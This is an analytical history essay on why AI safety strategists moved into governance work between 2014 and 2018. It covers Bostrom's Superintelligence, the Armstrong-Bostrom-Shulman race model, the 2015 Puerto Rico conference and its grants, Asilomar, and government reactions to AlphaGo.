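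Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the founding idea of the whole field as the belief that a small group of very clever people could save the world if they had enough compute, money and brainpower. The article argues for a broader movement and gives no dated evidence for this claim, which fits OpenAI better than the early MIRI, where people put more faith in ideas than in hardware. It also quotes an objection from Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. He said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

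OpenAI's history also undermines the claim that an outside safety group cannot build advanced AI first. By its own account, OpenAI was such a group in 2015, and within a few years it was one of the leading laboratories. It got there by growing large and relying on Microsoft for capital and computers. Rising hardware costs establish at most that a safety group is unlikely to build advanced AI first while staying small and independent.

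Defenders of the compute explanation can reply that founding a laboratory, joining one and going into policy all mean giving up on the small independent team. Compute would then explain why people abandoned that plan, while their skills and opportunities would explain where each of them went. This reply has some merit, since starting a frontier laboratory takes a great deal of investment, and research jobs at one usually require technical training that political scientists and lawyers lack. For many people, policy may have been the best option left.

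But on this version, compute explains much less of the turn to governance. A safety group could also still do technical research, working out methods and offering them to whichever company was ahead. Up to 2016, that work attracted far more new money than strategy did. The reply also doesn't apply to newcomers who had never expected a small team to succeed.

People could also have given up on the small team for reasons other than hardware costs. The small-team expectation was about the team's ideas as well as its size, and deep learning discredited some of those ideas before it became expensive. In 2013, when two graphics cards were still enough to produce a famous result, someone could have dropped the plan because neural networks were making progress and MIRI's kind of mathematics was not.

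## The case that the arguments of Superintelligence caused the turn

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the first developer to build superintelligence might gain power over everyone else. Developers who know this have a motive to hurry and skimp on safety, so getting them to cooperate makes a disaster less likely. This argument holds whether AI costs a thousand dollars to build or ten billion. If it moved people into policy, the book may explain the turn to governance better than the price of hardware does. The timing is consistent with this, since the book came out in July 2014, before the first grants for strategy work and before the main evidence about compute became public.

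### Why being first might matter so much

In chapter 5 Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world. His answer depended mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", a machine's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

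At intermediate takeoff speeds, a lead of a few months could be enough. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, then the AI does most of it and becomes superintelligent three months later. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months away from the point where its own AI does most of the work. Leads of that size are ordinary. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb and satellites, and found that the second country was between 1 and 60 months behind the first.

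The argument applies to any kind of leading project, and Bostrom did not claim to know how large the winning one would be. Some routes to superintelligence other than AI, such as scanning and simulating a human brain, would take a big, well-funded programme. AI might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he added that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either". He thought a small team more likely to succeed if AI depended on getting a few basic principles right, and if other researchers had already published most of the groundwork. A system with many parts that all needed careful tuning would probably take a larger project. His case for collaboration therefore did not depend on AI being compute-heavy.

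Bostrom also thought AI would be hard to monitor. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, if they noticed it. They might only need to watch the few best-funded projects to keep track of the leader, but they would also have to find small groups and individuals to stop all unauthorised work. Projects that need a lot of physical capital would be easier to watch, but he did not count AI among them, because AI research "requires only a personal computer". He suggested identifying capable people through their publications, degrees, conference talks and forum posts, whereas Hwang proposed monitoring chips four years later.

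Superintelligence already contained one premise of the compute argument, that capital-intensive projects are easier to monitor. Bostrom rejected the other premise, that AI is capital-intensive. A reader who later saw OpenAI's figures on training compute had to change their mind only about the second premise to conclude that governments could keep track of AI developers. The book may therefore have prepared people for the compute argument as well as giving them a different reason to turn to governance.

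### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave a mathematical version of the claim that competition makes AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, their technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, modelled several teams trying to build the first AI. Bostrom summarised the results in *Superintelligence* nine months later.

Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who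 wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this under three assumptions about what the teams know:

- Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.
- Each team knows only its own capability.
- Every team knows every team's capability.

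Suppose there are two teams whose capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake the leader, the rival has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake, and it has no reason to choose less.

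With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff would be about 0.3, and staying behind already gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

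More teams make the race closer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* teams leads the second best by an average of 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the chance of disaster averages 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.

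| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, and the number of teams also affects it. The three therefore proposed building trust, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge.

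Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, and in the book Bostrom wrote that each increase in information makes the race worse. The technical report qualifies this claim. When enmity is 0.5, as the table shows, teams that know everybody's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. Suppose that µ is 5, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, that enmity is 0.5, and that each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two.

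The model doesn't include hardware, but it has implications for the few-firms picture. Expensive hardware leaves fewer teams, which usually lowers the risk. It probably also makes differences in resources matter more than cutting corners (a higher µ), which lowers the risk again. So if AI needs a lot of compute, cooperation is easier to arrange but, on this model, less urgent. Visible hardware raises the risk, because companies that can estimate one another's hardware have a better idea of who is ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, since developers had no idea how hard AI would be to build.

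People who went into policy because of this model would have had the strongest reason to do so if AI was cheap and many teams could try to build it. The compute explanation holds only if people went into policy because AI was expensive. Both groups might have taken the same jobs, but they would have given different reasons.

### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom discussed hardware in chapter 14 and decided that it was not promising to work on, because faster progress was probably bad but there was little anyone could do about its pace. Faster computers would bring AI sooner, let less skilled programmers build it, and encourage brute-force methods that might be harder to control. They might also help small projects catch up with big ones, whose advantages include being able to afford more powerful computers. Bostrom was considering how fast computers improve in general, whereas Hwang's later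 proposals concerned who gets the chips, which governments have more influence over.

Bostrom defines a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears being overtaken by another. The rival doesn't have to be real. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close. Bostrom expected at least a mild race to build superintelligence, and possibly a severe one. States in such a race might attack each other's projects. A race between companies or universities would do less direct damage, but he thought the overall result could be almost as bad because most of the harm would come from neglected precautions.

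Bostrom argued that collaboration would reduce the hurry to develop AI, leave more resources for safety and let projects share ideas about controlling AI. He also expected it to spread the benefits more widely, which he considered fair because everybody bears the risk. Sharing the benefits would in turn make the race less fierce, since developers would have less reason to fight over them. He thought self-interest should lead most people to agree, because most would rather have one galaxy's worth of resources for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He allowed that this does not hold for people who care about being richer than others, or for utilitarians who think a billion galaxies of happy people are a billion times better than one.

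The best time to make such an agreement is early, while nobody knows who will win. But in 2014 few people took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate about it, and Bostrom worried that a joint project might speed AI up. He therefore proposed a moral norm that needed no formal agreement, which he called the common good principle. It holds that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit everyone, guided by widely shared moral ideals. Individuals and organisations would adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties.

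A company could put the principle into practice by promising to share any enormous profits. Bostrom suggested that shareholders keep everything up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and that the company distribute the rest equally among all people. A company that made $1.2 trillion in a year would give away $200 billion, or about $25 for each person alive today. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because any particular company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling. In 2020, other researchers turned the idea into a detailed proposal, the Windfall Clause.

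In chapter 15, Bostrom advised readers to choose problems that people must solve before superintelligence arrives, that are worth solving in a wide range of scenarios, and on which a little extra effort makes a large difference. World peace fails the last test because so many people already work on it. He proposed two objectives that pass, strategic analysis (roughly, finding out what would help) and capacity-building (roughly, preparing people and institutions to do it). Strategic analysis describes the AI strategy research of 2015 to 2017 very well, including the work that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded at Oxford.

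Neither objective amounts to lobbying for regulation, but some readers understood the book that way. Goertzel (2015), who was chairman of an AI company, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to work on it, in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. Chapter 5 of Bostrom's book does discuss governments nationalising projects or outlawing civilian research, but as things they might do if alarmed.

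### Cooperation with unknown developers

Supporters of the compute explanation can reply that these remedies can work only if the racers are few and known. Teams cannot merge with, invest in or learn to trust a lone hacker nobody has heard of. Bostrom partly accepted this, since he thought international coordination was more likely if governments could monitor all serious projects. On this view, the book gave people a reason to want cooperation, and expensive hardware later made it feasible.

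Bostrom argued that even if monitoring failed, many countries could still combine their resources in a joint project, which would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any rival had to stay small to avoid detection. But this works only if resources help a project win, an assumption close to the few-firms picture. The joint project could still lose to a hacker if one clever idea is enough.

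The common good principle is a public norm, so it can influence even developers whom nobody has identified. It is weakest against them, though, because they can ignore it without anyone noticing. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 post in an online reading group on the book, expected even known developers to abandon the principle. The commenter thought everyone would support it beforehand, but a party that gained an advantage was unlikely to share that advantage.

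The reply is right that cooperation needs known developers, but the companies that employed the leading researchers were already well known by early 2014. Anyone who had read Bostrom and feared a race among those companies could want cooperation, and approach them about it, without holding any view about hardware. The need for large amounts of compute adds a reason to think that no unknown group will overtake the known ones. That matters a great deal for a binding agreement, which is of little use if an outsider can win anyway, but it matters less for first conversations, which safety advocates and companies were only beginning to have in 2015.

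### Early criticism from inside the field

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, ran the *Superintelligence* reading group, which went through the book week by week from 2014 to 2015. She invited others to contribute objections, some of which bear directly on whether the book's arguments could justify a change of strategy.

Miles Brundage, who was working on responsible innovation (the study of how to steer new technologies toward social goals), made three criticisms in *Superintelligence 28*. He thought, among other things, that many of Bostrom's proposals depended on AI being easy to improve once it reached a certain level, and therefore on a fast takeoff. A highly secretive international project makes less sense if progress comes in many small steps over a long time. If takeoff is slow, coming second is also less of a disaster, and developers have less reason to take desperate risks.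 Bostrom had written that a fast or medium takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, but that he could not rule out the latter.

Brundage also thought the race model too simple. Companies compete for customers while governments compete for military power, and the two kinds of race affect each other. Safety and capability also might not be opposed. Customers may reward careful companies, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. The model would then be wrong to subtract safety from a team's score, and competition could even encourage precautions. He thought the model was mainly useful for examining assumptions and inspiring better models. He also thought "AI" was too broad a category for planning cooperation, because the need for cooperation depends on what kind of system people are building.

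In the same post, Grace noted that the book describes precautions purely as a penalty. If they were only that, no team would take any, even without competitors. But the winner has to live with its own AI, so it benefits from the precautions it took. Competition would then usually produce less safety than people want, but not the bare minimum. The equations in the 2013 report support her. Safety there falls to zero only when differences in capability disappear, and two fiercely hostile teams with µ at 1 still average a safety level of at least a third.

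The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed the premise that one project could win everything. In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) published his argument that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to take over. A small group with a technical lead still does less research than the rest of the world, so bigger groups overtake it, and the group normally does better by selling its technology. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered unlikely.

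Christiano's argument gave people a reason to drop the small-team expectation as early as October 2014, and it does not depend on the price of hardware. It also weakens the case for cooperation, because developers have less to race for if the winner cannot take everything. His objection did not settle the matter even within the reading group. Five months later, a software developer wrote under *Superintelligence 28* that the best software came from small teams of excellent programmers, and worried that an international project would run late and over budget.

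### What the book changed

The clearest practical result of the book was money for Bostrom's own field. In his 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage noted that Musk had recommended the book and had recently given $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of which would go toward a centre led by Bostrom. This connects the book with one of the first strategy institutions, but it does not show that many people changed their strategy, since Bostrom was already a strategist before the grant.

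Musk, one of the book's most prominent admirers, is also awkward evidence for its influence on strategy. He funded strategy research in 2015, but that December he also helped to start and fund OpenAI, which added a strong competitor to the race. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended fewer teams in most cases, and Bostrom had recommended collaboration. Musk may have agreed with the book about the danger but not the remedy, or he may have believed that a laboratory with better motives was worth the extra competition.

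The book's advice was also too general to explain in detail what people did next. Brundage admired the book but found its strategy chapters abstract and short on concrete suggestions. For instance, Bostrom recommended that AI companies invest in one another but didn't explain how to get them to do so in a competitive market. Brundage thought the common good principle was worth promoting among researchers but doubted it was much of an advance, because people had long called for building values into the governance of technology. In his reading group comments, he mentioned "a strategic analysis of AI governance" more than three years before Dafoe's agenda came out. He thought governing AI more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever arrived, since AI already affected billions of people. His example suggests that some people came to AI governance from the study of technology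 and society, with interests that Bostrom's book did not create.

The most direct link between the book and the later field is Bostrom's own work. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, an earlier version of a chapter they published in 2020, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what policy should aim for as superintelligence approaches, and addressed governments, technology companies, investors and non-governmental organisations. Dafoe later wrote the field's research agenda, so Bostrom clearly helped to shape the field. But a few colleagues developing a shared line of research are a much smaller group than the donors, researchers and job-seekers who made up the turn to governance.

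MIRI is again the most useful comparison, because it published the reading guide that Grace's group followed. The guide included the sections on monitoring and collaboration, so MIRI knew Bostrom's case for cooperation as well as the general argument about risk, but it did not turn toward governance. The arguments were therefore not enough to turn people already in the field toward governance. They could have had a much larger effect on newcomers, who learned about the risk and the case for cooperation from the same book.

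The book's effect on governments was likely to depend on how scientists and the public saw the subject. In chapter 5 Bostrom predicted that the major intelligence agencies would probably start watching AI projects once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near. He also warned that officials might avoid the subject if respected scientists shunned it, or if the public came to associate it with hype.

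## The case that recognition by AI researchers caused it: the 2015 Puerto Rico conference

If Bostrom was right about officials, people worried about AI could do little about policy until respected scientists changed their attitude. According to the recognition explanation, this happened around 2015 and the turn to governance followed. Once well-known AI researchers had said in public that safety deserved work, a university could open a centre on it, a donor could fund the centre without embarrassment, and a lawyer or political scientist could work there without harming their career. On this account, people moved into governance because institutions had become willing to listen. They didn't need a new belief about hardware or a new argument, since Bostrom's argument had been in print for months and MIRI's for years.

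### Four days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute held its conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, paid for it. The Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the purpose as bringing the "world's leading AI builders from academia and industry" together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants.

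People building AI helped to plan the conference and attended it. Four of the scientific committee's eleven members worked for Google: Peter Norvig, a director of research, and the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Eric Horvitz worked for Microsoft, and the other six were professors at Berkeley, Cornell, Imperial College London, Padua and MIT. The guests included Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and the founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano, from the older circle of writers on AI risk, also attended.

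Each of the programme's four themes had a short talk on Saturday morning and a three-hour session later. Saturday's session covered how to benefit from automation without harming workers. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke on whether an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI far beyond human ability, was science or fiction. Legg and Yudkowsky joined them for the panel. Monday's session on law and ethics, whose panel included Google's general counsel, covered liability for accidents, criminal uses of AI, and rules for military and financial systems.

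Half of the programme was about law and economics, but that half mostly dealt with products that were already on their way, such as self-driving cars. The programme had no session on competition between laboratories or countries, and none on hardware, though people may have talked about both in the breakout sessions on the beach. It lists no speaker or panellist as a government official.

The Institute kept journalists out and promised to share nobody's remarks without permission, so that people would speak frankly. As a result, there is little record of who persuaded whom, and the evidence that minds changed comes from people with a stake in the event. Open Philanthropy, which sent staff, thought that many prominent newcomers took the issue more seriously afterwards, but it wrote this to explain why it was giving the Institute money.

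### An easy letter to sign

The conference produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including DeepMind's founders and about six other people from Google. A week later Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, put the number of signatories above 4,000, and by the end of the year it was over 8,600. Prominent signatories include Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of Nvidia.

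The mildly worded letter recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, superintelligence or regulation. Even Goertzel signed, despite his objections to what he saw as Bostrom's call for regulation. A signature therefore shows that a researcher considered safety a proper subject for research, but not that the researcher expected a catastrophe or wanted governments to act. The signatories also listed processing power among the reasons for recent progress, alongside data and better theory, but drew no conclusion about who would be able to build AI.

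Leading researchers had already looked at the question before 2015. In 2008 and 2009, Horvitz and Selman chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on it. Some professional recognition therefore came about six years before the conference, without any turn to governance. The recognition in 2015 was larger in scale and more public, and new funding soon followed.

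### What the priorities document asked for

The letter came with a longer document, which *AI Magazine* published later that year. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of worthwhile research. Under law and ethics they listed five subjects:

- **Liability.** Who should pay when a self-driving car or a drone causes harm, and does existing internet law cover such cases?
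- **Machine ethics.** How should a car weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a large and nearly certain material cost, and should national standards decide?
- **Weapons.** Can autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law, and if states banned them, could anyone define autonomy precisely enough to enforce the ban?
- **Privacy.** How far should the right to privacy limit what AI systems learn from cameras, phone lines and emails?
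- **Professional ethics.** What part should computer scientists play in the law and ethics of AI?

They then added two general questions about policy. One was which policies are worth studying and how people might enact them. The other was how to judge a policy. They suggested asking whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether anyone can enforce it, how much it reduces risk, whether it stifles useful technology, whether people would adopt it, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. In 2018, Dafoe also included verification among his conditions for international agreement.

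The document lists all of this, along with a section on jobs and inequality, under short-term priorities. Its long-term part, on AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, covers mathematical verification, goal specification, security and human control, and is entirely technical apart from some forecasting. So in early 2015, Russell and colleagues presented governance as a response to cars, drones and unemployment, and the most extreme risks as a problem for engineers. The leading figures in the turn to governance instead wanted institutions to deal with the most extreme risks.

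### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January Musk promised the Institute $10 million for research, explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the Institute's own announcement of the grants, also wrote that this widespread agreement moved him. This is the best evidence for the recognition explanation because it is the reason a donor gave when he acted.

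But Musk was worried before any of them signed. He had already recommended *Superintelligence*, and he came to Puerto Rico as a speaker. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), a press release about the largest of the resulting grants, attributes the growth of Bostrom's institute to his book's success. Each organisation credited its own contribution. Quite possibly both were right, and the book convinced Musk that there was a problem while the letter convinced him that there were competent people to fund.

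The Institute called for proposals within weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million to universities and other non-profit bodies. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 were for small groups of researchers. Centre grants of up to $1.5 million were for AI policy, including forecasting. A centre was to compare possible policies, whether global or national, compulsory or voluntary, including ones that might monitor "software, hardware, projects, individuals, etc." The idea of governing AI through hardware was therefore in print in January 2015, three years before Hwang's paper, but only as one item in a list of possible research topics.

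Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in all, about fifteen times what the Institute gave out. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 so that more good proposals could be funded, and Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, helped read the applications. On 1 July the Institute announced 37 grants.

### Where the grants went

The annual report gives the size of every grant. They add up to $6.70 million, rather less than the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute states as the total. Sorting them by title and published summary gives this division:

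| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60.1% |
| Strategic AI research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22.4% |
| Law, ethics and weapons | 4 | $558,892 | 8.3% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 3 | $268,980 | 4.0% |
| Economics and work | 2 | $145,318 | 2.2% |
| Education | 2 | $199,807 | 3.0% |

Governance, broadly defined to include the centre, law, strategy and economics, received 37% of the money. Three-fifths of that went to the centre in a single grant. Excluding that grant, governance received 19% of the remaining money.

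Most of the money went to technical research on any reasonable count, though some of the classifications are arguable. A $200,000 project on AI threats to the financial system is counted here as technical, and counting it as governance would raise governance's share to 40%. The centre also planned technical research, and if half of its money went to that, governance's share would fall to 26% and the technical share would rise to 71%.

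The organisers intended from the start for governance research to receive a minority share. When Musk made his gift, CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical AI research. The call for proposals set out a rough expected split of 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. Governance ended up with close to the 35% planned for policy, law, ethics and economics, while technical work received more than planned, mainly at the expense of education.

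The smaller governance grants also had little to do with catastrophe. They paid for a study of liability, a code of ethics for AI researchers, work on human control of weapons, and a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, which its organisers hoped officials would attend. Only the three strategy grants, worth 4% of the total, clearly concerned the arrival of very advanced AI. One went to AI Impacts, which was comparing the brain with supercomputers to estimate when there would be enough hardware for human-level AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* does not describe any interest in who would own that hardware.

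The conference is therefore hard to describe as the start of the turn to governance. Its first large effect was to bring university computer scientists into safety research, though Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented, perhaps because some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn. MIRI's staff attended the conference and signed the open letter, and MIRI received $250,000 for work on aligning superintelligence with human interests, but it kept working on mathematics. Recognition gave people the means to do more of what they were already doing, which for most of them was technical work.

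Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants in 2017 and believed they had increased the "perceived legitimacy" of safety research. In a second open letter in 2015, over 3,000 people in AI and robotics, including six past presidents of the AAAI, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Having already spoken about the effects of their work, many researchers were evidently ready to ask for laws, but on weapons, where the harm was easy to picture, and not on general AI.

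### The centre at Oxford and Cambridge

The most important grant for the history of governance was the $1.5 million for a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre ran jointly. If spread over three years, it came to $500,000 a year, compared with the roughly $800,000 the whole field had spent on strategy in 2014. The University of Oxford described a team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. It quoted Cecilia Tilli, who worked at Bostrom's institute, as saying that growing interest was "enabling policy analysts to engage in the field for the first time".

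Tilli was doing the hiring at the time, and the remark nearly states the recognition explanation. Later history supports that explanation. *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018) describes GovAI, the Oxford programme that Dafoe and Bostrom directed, as the main research programme to grow out of the centre. Only a few steps separated the Puerto Rico conference from GovAI: a letter, a gift, a call for proposals that reserved its largest grants for policy, and the centre.

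Bostrom had already recommended strategic analysis in his book, and the money let his institute hire people for a plan it already had. This path therefore doesn't include a change of mind. Recognition is a good explanation of why the work could grow in 2015, but a much weaker one of why anybody wanted to do it.

By August 2018 GovAI was studying China's AI strategy, races between developers, and the worldwide distribution of AI talent and hardware. Jade Leung, a researcher there, was also working on relations between governments and private firms. Creighton quotes a summary of one of her talks, according to which private firms were the only prominent actors with declared ambitions to build AGI and led the most advanced research. This few-firms picture is based on the firms' ambitions and achievements, without reference to the cost of their computers.

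### A guest list of builders

The organisers invited the "leading AI builders", which implies they believed these people were few and could be identified. In this respect the conference fits the few-firms picture better than the fear of an unknown programmer in a basement. The committee included four Google employees, so the organisers clearly also thought that the companies mattered.

This is weak evidence about compute, though. Organisers of any scientific meeting invite the leading names, even in fields where the equipment is cheap. Two of the four people who gave talks on creating human-level AI were university professors, and a third came from Vicarious, a company with far fewer resources than Google. Someone who held the small-team expectation could have drawn up much the same list by assuming that the decisive idea would come from somebody already known in the field. The call for proposals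 also allowed project grants to cover only modest spending on equipment, including computers. The organisers seem to have thought of AI as the work of identifiable experts. To hold the few-firms picture, they would also have had to believe that experts without a rich employer would fall behind, and nothing published around the conference states that.

### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, from 3 to 8 January 2017. It produced 23 principles. The fifth, on avoiding races, is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Two neighbouring principles call for exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers, and for a culture of cooperation and trust among developers.

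The race clause was new. Neither the 2015 letter nor the priorities document mentions competition between developers, although Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled it in 2013. By 2017 their concern had become a principle agreed at a meeting of leading researchers. Both Bostrom's arguments and recognition by researchers contributed, since the principle's content came from the arguments and the conferences brought together people whose agreement counted. Events may also have helped, since OpenAI was founded and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in the two years between the meetings.

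The clause refers to teams, whatever their size or hardware, and provides no means of enforcement. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn 2017), the AI professor Susan Craw thought that cooperation among people racing to a product would be hard to achieve and to police, unless developers simply accepted the principle. Musk said that companies more or less had to race, because otherwise a competitor that did would crush them. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who had spoken at Puerto Rico, argued that cutting corners makes sense only for someone who expects to keep most of the benefit. His point is close to Bostrom's argument for sharing the benefits.

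Recognition by researchers did eventually influence a legislature. According to the Future of Life Institute, on 30 August 2018 California unanimously adopted legislation supporting the principles. That was more than three and a half years after the Puerto Rico conference, and by then governments had begun to take an interest in AI for other reasons.

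## The case that political events caused it: governments take up AI after 2016

The political explanation is that AI-risk strategists turned to governance because governments had become interested in AI for other reasons. This interest arose between 2016 and 2018 from AlphaGo's victories at Go, worries about jobs and rivalry between countries. If this explanation is right, strategists' governance work should have grown afterwards, and they should have cited governments' interest as a reason.

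### AlphaGo in Seoul and Beijing

South Korea was the first to react after AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol by four games to one on 15 March 2016. Two days later, President Park Geun-hye described the match as a wake-up call at a hastily arranged meeting, as HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reported. Her government promised to spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on AI by 2020, and six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, agreed to support a research centre. Park also announced a council to overhaul the country's research spending, and renewed her calls for labour reform the same day.

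The early spending looks modest compared with that promise. Korea Exposé's *A Year After AlphaGo* puts the government's investment in joint AI projects with companies at 20.2 billion won, about $18 million, though this may be only part of the total. The match made AI a political subject in Seoul, but Park wanted new industries and jobs, and the match created no obvious demand for advice about catastrophic risk.

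The usual story is that AlphaGo gave China a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the United States felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a GovAI study, and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* both rely on the same New York Times interview with two professors who had advised the Chinese government. Quartz describes the professors as unnamed. Ding adds some independent evidence. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" rose more sharply after the match than at any other time in 2016, and in April military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, the authorities blocked live coverage.

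But Chinese AI policy predates AlphaGo. Ding traces part of it to a 2015 programme for the internet economy and to the armed forces, which began investing more in AI after the US Department of Defense announced a new technology strategy in 2014. AlphaGo probably added urgency to plans officials were already making.

### Washington asks for advice

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. In June it asked the public for comments, and the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps* (2016) counts 161 responses. This gave people worried about AI risk an opening, since even a small institute could address the government by writing a letter. MIRI, Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price all responded.

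Their advice was less political than the political explanation would suggest. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from several responses. In MIRI's own, Andrew Critch argued that AI researchers should learn to search for ways their systems could fail, as computer security experts do, and should start developing a theory of very capable systems before anyone builds one. Bostrom recommended four technical research topics:

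- supervising a system that gets little feedback;
- making sure that a system does not resist interruption;
- preventing a system from earning its rewards by unintended shortcuts;
- working out what people value from how they behave.

MIRI chose the extracts for their relevance to safety and warned that it had cut some context, so the full responses may contain more about policy. Still, when a government asked the leading AI strategist how to address long-term risk, at least a large part of his answer was to fund computer science.

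The National Science and Technology Council (2016) published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October. It put general AI at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the worries were justified. It said the government could best prepare by addressing the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and funding longer-term research. MIRI nevertheless called the report "very promising". The report acknowledged the debate about AI risk, cited one of MIRI's papers and discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems that Google researchers and others had published that year.

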